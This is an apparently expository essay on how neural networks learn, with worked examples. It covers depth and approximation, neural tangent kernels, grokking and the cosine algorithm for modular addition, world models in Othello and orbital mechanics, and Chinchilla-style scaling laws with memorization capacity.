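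Functions built up in small steps are another favourable class. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that for such functions the error depends on the largest number of inputs to any one step, rather than on d. For example, a function that combines 100 inputs in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one number is left, has 99 steps with two inputs each. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, the bound for each step is about 10 parameters, so about 1,000 may be enough in total, where the general bound was 10⁵⁰. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) argues that deep networks can use this structure because their layers can follow the steps, while a network with one hidden layer has no comparable guarantee.

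### What depth adds

Matus Telgarsky found a simple function that shows the advantage of depth. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units compute it:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

Feeding the output back in gives T(T(x)), which rises and falls twice, and each further application doubles the number of teeth. After ten applications, the curve has 512 teeth made of 1,024 straight pieces. A deep network computes it with ten layers of two units, 20 units in all. A network with one hidden layer adds hinges together, and each hinge contributes at most one kink, so it needs at least 1,023 units to produce the curve's 1,023 kinks.

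*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) states the general principle that adding two sawtooth functions adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them multiplies those numbers. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned this into a theorem for every whole number k. For k = 10, there is a network with 2,008 layers and 3,012 units that no ReLU network with at most ten layers and 1,024 units can approximate with an average error below 1/64.

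The sawtooth also shows how interpolation can fail. Suppose we know the curve's height at 100 points. Most of its 512 teeth contain none of these points, so joining them with straight lines gives the wrong height almost everywhere. Someone who had worked out the tent map and how many times it is repeated could calculate the height at any point. A deep network can represent that rule compactly.

Telgarsky's theorem doesn't address whether gradient descent would find the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem's value "conceptual". The advantage also depends on how we measure a network's size. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), it disappears when we use a norm, which measures how large the weights are, instead of counting units. The teeth exist only because every layer doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 after ten layers. If we scale the tent down to a sixth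 of its height, composing it ten times gives a single tent with about 1/118,000 of the original height.

### Predictions as weighted sums of similarities

Kernel regression gives "interpolation" an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the hull. The prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and fitting sets the coefficients. Each training example contributes in proportion to its similarity to x.

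We can apply this to the three earlier points, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). A common choice of kernel is K(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²), which is 1 when the inputs are equal and drops quickly as they move apart. With b = 0, the coefficients that match all three points are about 1.68, 0.64 and 4.73. The fitted function gives a reasonable 4.36 at x = 2.5, but outside the range of the training inputs it shows the behaviour that critics have in mind. It drops to 1.75 at x = 4 and to practically zero at x = 10, because no training input is close to 10.

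But the line f(x) = wx is also a kernel machine, with K(x, x′) = xx′. When training starts from zero, the fitted w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so wx is a weighted sum of the products x₁x, x₂x and x₃x. The fitted line predicts 6.57 at x = 4 and 16.4 at x = 10. Under this kernel, 10 is more similar to 3 than 3 is to itself. A model can therefore be built entirely from comparisons with training examples and still follow a trend indefinitely. How far beyond the training examples its predictions stay accurate depends on the kernel.

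### The kernel inside a network

Every network has a kernel of its own. When training corrects the output for one example, it changes the weights, and this also moves the output for other inputs. In the line, a step that raises the output at x = 3 by 0.9 raises the output at x = 4 by 1.2. For a network, the strength of this side effect is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

where each gradient lists how the output responds to a small change in each parameter, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018.

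The kernel usually changes as the weights change, but in very wide networks it can stay almost fixed. Suppose a hidden layer has m units and the output is the sum of their values, each multiplied by 1/√m. To change the output by 1, each unit's value need only change by 1/√m, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With a million units, each changes by a thousandth. The network's function therefore changes a lot while its internal features barely change. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2024), a very wide network with suitable starting weights, a squared loss and a small learning rate is equivalent to kernel regression, with a kernel that the architecture determines.

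Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. According to Simon and colleagues, the curve-fitting description here lets us accurately predict the average error on new data for any target function, if we account for the structure of the inputs. Since the kernel depends on the architecture, the description also lets us calculate which functions an architecture is biased toward, at least in this regime.

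If the multiplier is 1/m instead, each unit's value has to change by about 1, because m × 1/m × 1 = 1, so the features must change too. This change is called feature learning. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant and changed only that constant between runs. With a constant of 30, the network's weights barely moved, although its loss fell. With 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

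The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* describes an infinite-width limit in which features change. This limit did better than the kernel limit in tests, but it was so much harder to compute that the tests covered only networks with very few layers or linear units.

### Domingos's theorem

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved that, for very small learning rates, a trained network of any width has the form of the kernel formula above. K is then what he called the path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernel's values over the course of training. He concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

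The small-step requirement is the lesser problem. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends the theorem to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that depends on the squares of the learning rates. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for classifiers.

The larger problem is that Domingos's coefficients change with the new input x, as he acknowledged in a remark after the proof. In ordinary kernel regression, the coefficients are fixed. If they could vary with x in any way, nearly every function would fit the formula, since we could set a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x₁) and the other coefficients to zero. Domingos's coefficients are more constrained, because each is an average of how strongly the loss pushed on one example's output during training, weighted by that example's similarity to x at the time. Courtois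 and colleagues still find them hard to interpret. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, rather than the network itself.

This weakens the conclusion about representations, because the kernel at each moment depends on the network's features at that moment, and the theorem is therefore compatible with features that change completely. We also can't compute the path kernel until training is over, which makes it useful for explaining a prediction afterwards but not for forecasting one. Domingos notes that inputs far apart in the ordinary sense, such as the peaks of a sine wave, can be close under the path kernel, so being a kernel machine in his sense doesn't confine a network to the neighbourhood of its data.

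Experiments are better evidence of such confinement. Courtois and colleagues found that small networks could solve simple tasks perfectly, and that the kernel helped explain how. When they trained a network to recover a flat shape from its boundary, it failed on shapes too different from those in its training set.

### A task with one relevant input

Learning features can greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the output is the cube of the first one, y = x₁³.

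A kernel that treats all directions alike does not favour x₁. There are about 167 million ways to multiply three of the inputs together, allowing repeats, and the kernel needs roughly that many examples to learn the cube. With 10,000 examples, it can learn little more than the linear part of the target, 3x₁, which leaves 40% of the variation unexplained.

A network that learns features can find x₁ first. Early in training, gradient descent moves a hidden unit's incoming weights roughly in proportion to the average of y times each input. This average is 3 for x₁, and would be zero for the other 999 inputs with unlimited data. With 10,000 examples, chance errors in those 999 averages form a vector of length about 1.2, so the weights turn mostly towards x₁. Once the units respond mainly to x₁, the network only has to fit a curve with one input, and 10,000 points are plenty for that. In the kernel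 regime the gradient points the same way, but the weights move too little for this to help.

Simon and colleagues cite proofs that fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets like this, where the output depends on a few directions in the input. The advantage relies on an early signal that points to the relevant inputs, and noisy sparse parity has no such signal.

A statistician who knew that only x₁ mattered could drop the other inputs and do just as well with ordinary regression. The network's advantage in this example is that it learns from the data which input matters.

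### Where linear models predict real networks

Simon and colleagues want to build a theory of training that they call learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would use the way training unfolds to predict coarse quantities, such as the average error, rather than individual weights. Much of their evidence comes from models simple enough to solve, with linear models as the main example. Kernel regression reproduces double descent and the steady fall in error as the amount of data grows. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) takes place in a nearly linear regime.

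The main faults of linear models are that they often overestimate how much data a network needs, as the cubic example illustrates, and that they describe the course of training poorly. In the hand-fitted line, the slope of the loss changes at a constant rate of 9.33 per unit of w. This rate is called the curvature, and 2 divided by it gives the learning-rate limit of about 0.21. In a network, the curvature isn't constant. When engineers train a typical network on all its data at every step with learning rate η, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling. This can't happen in a linear regression, because its curvature never changes.

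Even a network that can only compute linear functions trains differently from linear regression. If we remove the nonlinearities from a deep network, its layers multiply together into a single linear map. Suppose the target has two independent parts, one ten times as strong as the other, and we scale the inputs so that they favor neither part. Linear regression reduces the error on both parts by the same fraction at every step. A two-layer linear network that starts with small weights learns the stronger part roughly ten times sooner, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weights, which are still small. Both methods can reach the same final function, but they produce different functions if training stops early.

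Outside the kernel regime, the programme has also worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that features still change during training as networks get wider. Engineers can then choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. However, Simon and colleagues say that no unified theory yet covers models that, like real networks, are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters.

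In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a short note he calls a "hot take", Vaintrob accepts that linear regression predicts double descent and the broad effects of scale surprisingly well, at least for fairly shallow networks. He suggests this is because many weight updates affect only a small group of similar inputs, such as those that lead a language model to complete "Barack" with "Obama". If the network represents those inputs with a few features, and both the data and the desired output vary smoothly over the group, then each update is close to a small linear regression.

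The argument depends on the features having few dimensions. Otherwise the examples would all be far apart, as they are in pixel space, and an update would have no groups of neighbours to affect. Vaintrob expects a network to resemble a collection of different regressions, some covering broad groups of inputs and others narrow ones, with a mixture of linear and nonlinear learning at every scale. He isn't confident of this, and testing it would require identifying the features inside a trained network.

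## What do trained networks compute internally?

Checking Vaintrob's picture requires knowing a network's features, and nobody knows them for most networks. The exceptions come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the steps by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. The field's most complete result concerns a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 40 is 27.

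### Generalizing long after memorizing

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It had about 226,000 parameters, far fewer than current language models, which are also transformers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

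Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 41 comes after 40. This makes interpolation between raw inputs useless. The training examples most similar to 100 + 40 are those that share one of its numbers in the same position, such as 100 + 41 or 7 + 40. None of them has the same answer as 100 + 40, so a program that copied the answer of the most similar example would do worse than guessing.

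The network soon matched every training example and its training loss fell close to zero, but its accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Power, Burda and colleagues had discovered and named this delayed generalization in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible equations. It matched the training examples in under 1,000 steps, showed little sign of generalizing before 100,000, and needed close to a million to get the held-out equations right. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on 25–30% of the possible equations, and each percentage point less data lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, five points less data would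 make it take five to eight times as long.

### Addition on a circle

After training, Nanda's network places each number on a circle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

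and its counterpart for the sine, where w = 2πk/113. To score a possible answer c, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results.

For example, if a = 100, b = 40 and c = 27, then a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the five frequencies are weighted equally, 27 scores 5, the highest possible, while the neighbouring answers, 26 and 28, each score −1.97. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a full turn doesn't change a cosine.

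One frequency would hardly be enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112/113 of a turn from the right one, so 35 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. Across all the frequencies, 35 totals only 1.40, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 11 and 43, total 2.59.

### Removing parts of the network

A formula can resemble a network's output without describing how the network produces it. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect.

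The network produces 113³ scores (about 1.44 million), one for each possible answer to each sum. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to these scores by ordinary least squares, and it explained 95% of the variance. When they replaced the network's scores with this formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the network's departures from the formula were slightly increasing the loss.

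They also tested the hidden layer. According to the formula, the output should depend on ten combinations of hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

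A defender of the curve-fitting description can fairly say that this network fits a curve made of cosines. But the training data didn't contain cosines, and the researchers hadn't supplied them as basis functions. The researchers found the cosines by examining the trained weights.

### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training, using two measures they defined. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm even for examples it had memorized.

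| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore forms gradually, mostly before the test loss improves. The sudden improvement comes at the end, when the network loses the memorized solution that had been interfering with its answers.

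Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It works much like the penalty on large weights that statisticians use in ridge regression. The memorized solution and the algorithm both match the training data, but the algorithm does so with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues. Memorizing requires larger weights with every extra example, while the algorithm needs the same weights however many examples there are, so memorizing needs smaller weights than the algorithm only below some amount of data. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would stop generalizing if trained further on too little data, and that a network trained on close to that amount would generalize only partly. Their experiments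 confirmed both predictions.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, however. Nanda's networks never generalized without it or some other regularization, but the network that Power and colleagues trained on division generalized without any. Researchers can calculate the measures of progress only after they have worked out the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when the jump will come.

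Grokking, a delayed jump in test performance, does not by itself show that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that, like kernel regression, predicts from similarities. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They trace the delay to how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. For modular addition, the evidence that a network has learned an algorithm comes from its weights and from ablations.

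### Why a good fit does not identify the method

Nanda's network matched its training data by memorizing it after 1,400 passes, and by using trigonometry after 14,000. We can't tell which method the network is using from how well it fits the training data. Test accuracy distinguishes these two cases, but it can't always distinguish memorization from an algorithm, because a lookup table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answer as the algorithm on every input. The table and the algorithm would be the same function, or the same curve, computed in different ways.

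The curve-fitting description leaves out these results because "curve" refers to the relation between inputs and outputs, and the ablations concern the steps in between. Someone who knows only that the network fits the data can't predict that deleting ten combinations of hidden units will destroy its accuracy, or that deleting everything else will improve its loss.

A network's architecture and task don't determine which method it learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks much like Nanda's, trained on the same sums, often learn a different method, which it calls Pizza, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Changes in a network's width and in the strength of its attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input, switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

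*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In the worked example, frequency 14 narrows the answer to 27 and other numbers spaced about 8 apart, such as 19 and 35, and the remaining frequencies rule out all of these except 27. Groups of units in Pizza networks also favour evenly spaced sets of answers, and the result is where the sets overlap.

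### The program synthesis hypothesis

Modular addition is a favourite example of a much broader hypothesis that is common among interpretability researchers and at the leading AI companies. The hypothesis is that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a computation built from simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs.

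The hypothesis draws on an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. This learner considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. No computer can do this exactly, and even approximations are too slow to be practical. Supporters of the hypothesis suggest that gradient descent finds similar programs in a completely different way.

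The evidence that trained networks learn something like a program extends beyond arithmetic. Researchers who traced connections in an Inception image network found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The network reuses simpler detectors, such as those for edges, across many categories, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine. The hypothesis would also explain Zhang's experiment, in which networks memorized random labels. A short program can map real photographs to their true labels, but the shortest program for random labels is a list of them.

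One critic objected that programs can be seen as fancy curves, so the hypothesis adds nothing. Its supporters agree that every program computes a function, but they claim that training tends to end at compact programs, even though it looks like generic function fitting. They say that polynomial regression and kernel methods don't do this in any interesting sense. Those methods search only a narrow class of functions that an analyst chose in advance, whereas a network can express nearly any efficient program. This reply answers the charge of triviality, because a lookup table and an algorithm can compute the same function and still be different programs, but it doesn't show that training usually finds the algorithm.

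Another complaint is that "program synthesis" already names a field, about sixty years old, that searches restricted sets of programs with tools such as logic solvers and random sampling. Supporters of the hypothesis use the term for a general-purpose search without such restrictions. They also contrast it with brute-force enumeration, which is one of the established field's basic techniques. The critic suggested "program induction" instead. The reply was that "induction" suggests predicting sequences and poorly fits learning by trial and reward, and that gradient descent seems to construct a program rather than pick one from a list. The critic then reread the argument with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", found it much clearer, and asked who would disagree with it. He expected networks to find solutions that are fairly simple but not the simplest, with tangled and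 fragile connections like those of a biological system.

Supporters concede two larger gaps. First, nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. If the weights change gradually from a setting that memorizes to one that uses trigonometry, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, with no obvious point where one program becomes the other. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent, which uses only local slopes, could carry out a search that is intractable when done directly.

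Most trained networks also look like a mess inside. Supporters of the hypothesis that networks learn programs reply that a neuroscientist who probed the transistors of an old games console would see a mess too, even though the console runs programs. This is a good reason not to treat the mess as a refutation, but it also means that no finding, tidy or messy, could count against the hypothesis unless its supporters specify beforehand what they expect to find.

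Power and colleagues' less famous results are a better test. They trained the same kind of network on a range of formulas modulo 97. On x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the training allotted, even when trained on 95% of the table, and apparently only memorized the examples. A program for this formula is only slightly longer than one for addition, so this is another short program, like noisy sparse parity, that training has trouble finding.

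### Arithmetic in language models

Nanda's network was trained on one task with heavy regularization, whereas language models are trained on text in which arithmetic is only one of many subjects. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computations of Llama3-8B and three other models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They identified the important parts by swapping values between runs. For example, they ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers shifted. In the later half of the network, about 200 hidden units per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

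Many of these units follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Several such rules together can single out an answer such as 158. If another unit favoured answers ending in 8, the two would narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units for each operation to rules of this sort. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table. They studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000 that each fit in a single token.

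*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that three language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction, and add them using a version of Nanda's circular method. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable numbers describes a model's internal state better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

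The two findings partly agree. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part in a more complicated mechanism. Nanda's network also adds up partial clues, each of which fits many answers, until only one answer satisfies them all. But its clues come from a single formula that covers every sum, while a collection of separate rules can leave some sums uncovered. Knowing whether a model uses a single formula or separate rules helps predict where it will make mistakes, but a high score on familiar sums isn't enough to determine which it uses.

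### Board positions in Othello

Researchers also ask whether a network that predicts sequences learns a model of the situation that produces them, called a world model. They often test this with the board game Othello. The network is given only lists of moves, but it can't reliably predict legal moves without some information about the board. Researchers look for this information with probes, small regressions that estimate the state of the board from the network's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The result also depends on whether the probe classifies pieces as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

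In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on millions of Othello games and trained them further on small datasets in which each board position had a random label, 0 or 1. Before this further training, the networks' top prediction was a legal move at least about 90% of the time. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels when the positions differ.

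A transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure, where 1 is perfect, after its Othello training and 0.71 without it. On the second measure, it scored 0.62 with the training and 0.84 without. A recurrent network, an older type, improved from 0.23 to 0.63 on the first measure with the training but got worse on the second.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a network to draw the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks also tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. We should expect this, because the loss at each turn depends only on how well the network predicts the next move. But the test measures what a network carries over to a new task, and the network might compute more of the board when it plays.

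### Planets and the law of gravity

The contrast between prediction and explanation is sharper in physics. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse as the result of a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining over 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but for one sample of solar systems the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For each of four other samples, it returned a different, equally senseless formula.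 When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the transformer had little chance to infer a planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path. But the path does reveal how gravitational pull changes with distance, and the transformer's answers were wrong about that too.

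*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network ordinary numbers and used a squared-error loss. They also added a little noise to the training inputs so the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. Its predictions improved, but it still didn't represent the force precisely.

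Shortening the network's memory was the decisive change. With the last 100 positions as input, the network's internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

A small calculation shows why two positions favour the force. Over a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

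2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so only the acceleration, which comes from the force, is left to learn. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time of 0.2, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1. Over the next 0.2, a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The last term moves that point 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

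Liu and colleagues call the network with the long memory a "curve-fitter" and the one with the short memory a "physicist". Both learned by regression on the same data with the same loss, so the labels describe what the trained networks compute rather than how they learned. The curve-fitter was more accurate on long forecasts, because a fit to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that the physicist would do better on motion unlike anything in its training data, but they haven't tested this.

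## Do parameter counts and scaling laws explain what a model can do?

Engineers planning a large training run don't know which algorithm the network will learn, but they can forecast its loss. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs that relates loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The evidence for these forecasts is much stronger than the evidence for treating the number of parameters as a measure of ability, which is common in public discussion.

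### How to spend a training budget

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows, so every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about the same percentage. They concluded that an engineer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The later Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

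Kaplan and colleagues' advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Many of the models in Kaplan's study were also very small.

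Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With a thousand times as much computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 166 times as large and the training text about 6 times as long, while Hoffmann's makes both about 32 times as large.

### A formula for the loss

One of Hoffmann's three methods was to fit this formula to the final losses of all the runs:

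L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. In the earlier example, where "mat" followed a phrase 60% of the time and "roof" 40%, no model could achieve a loss below 0.67. The term A/N^α is the extra loss a network with N parameters would have even after perfect training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps.

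The fit is itself a regression, with five parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters leaves 46% of the parameter term, and a tenfold increase in data leaves 52% of the data term. We can use the formula to compare two ways of spending a similar budget:

| | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
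|---|---|---|
| Ideal loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Parameter term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By a common approximation, training takes 6ND arithmetic operations, so the smaller model's run takes about 17% more computation. With its data cut to 1.2 trillion tokens to equalize the budgets, its predicted loss is still 1.94. The difference in loss in the table, 0.057 before rounding, means that the smaller model gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on geometric average.

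The smaller model does better because the larger one was trained on too little data for its size. Increasing the parameter count N by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of α × A/N^α, and increasing the amount of training text D by 1% lowers it by about 1% of β × B/D^β. Both changes require the same extra compute, so the best split of a compute budget makes these two products equal. For the larger model they are 0.018 and 0.070, so adding 1% more text would lower the loss about four times as much as adding 1% more parameters.

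DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from much smaller runs that the best model for Gopher's computing budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, though it did worse in four subjects, including formal logic. Although the two runs also differed slightly in optimizer and in how they split text into tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no other pair at that scale, their risky forecast came true.

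### Fitting the formula again

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the published constants. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart by reading the position and colour of each point, then repeated the fit. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

They found two faults in the original. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Stopping early also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

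The new constants give a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla, the smaller model, still has the lower loss, but by about half the previous margin. They also remove an inconsistency. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new constants give about 20 as well, and the two products that should be equal are both about 0.028 for Chinchilla.

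The two versions differ more when we extrapolate. Suppose a model had unlimited parameters but only Gopher's 300 billion tokens. The parameter term would vanish, and the published constants would give a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, so no model could match Chinchilla on that much text. The new constants give 1.95 for the unlimited model and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so a large enough model could. The estimates of E differ by 0.12, twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the entropy of natural text, but nobody has measured that directly, and the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

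Developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter in every model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers train them well beyond that ratio. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### What the number of parameters limits

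A network can't store unlimited information in a limited number of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the limit by training small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

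After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to write out the sequences using the model's probabilities, and counted this saving as the amount memorized. The saving grew as they added sequences, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

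Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorization. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on small transformers, which stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. In both experiments, the amount a model could memorize grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. For comparison, the 50,000 random labels that Zhang's Inception network matched contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

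Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, where a model can also learn general patterns. Test loss rose as the information in the training text approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity, which is another case of double descent. This may be because a model that can't store every passage separately can lower its loss further only by using what the passages share.

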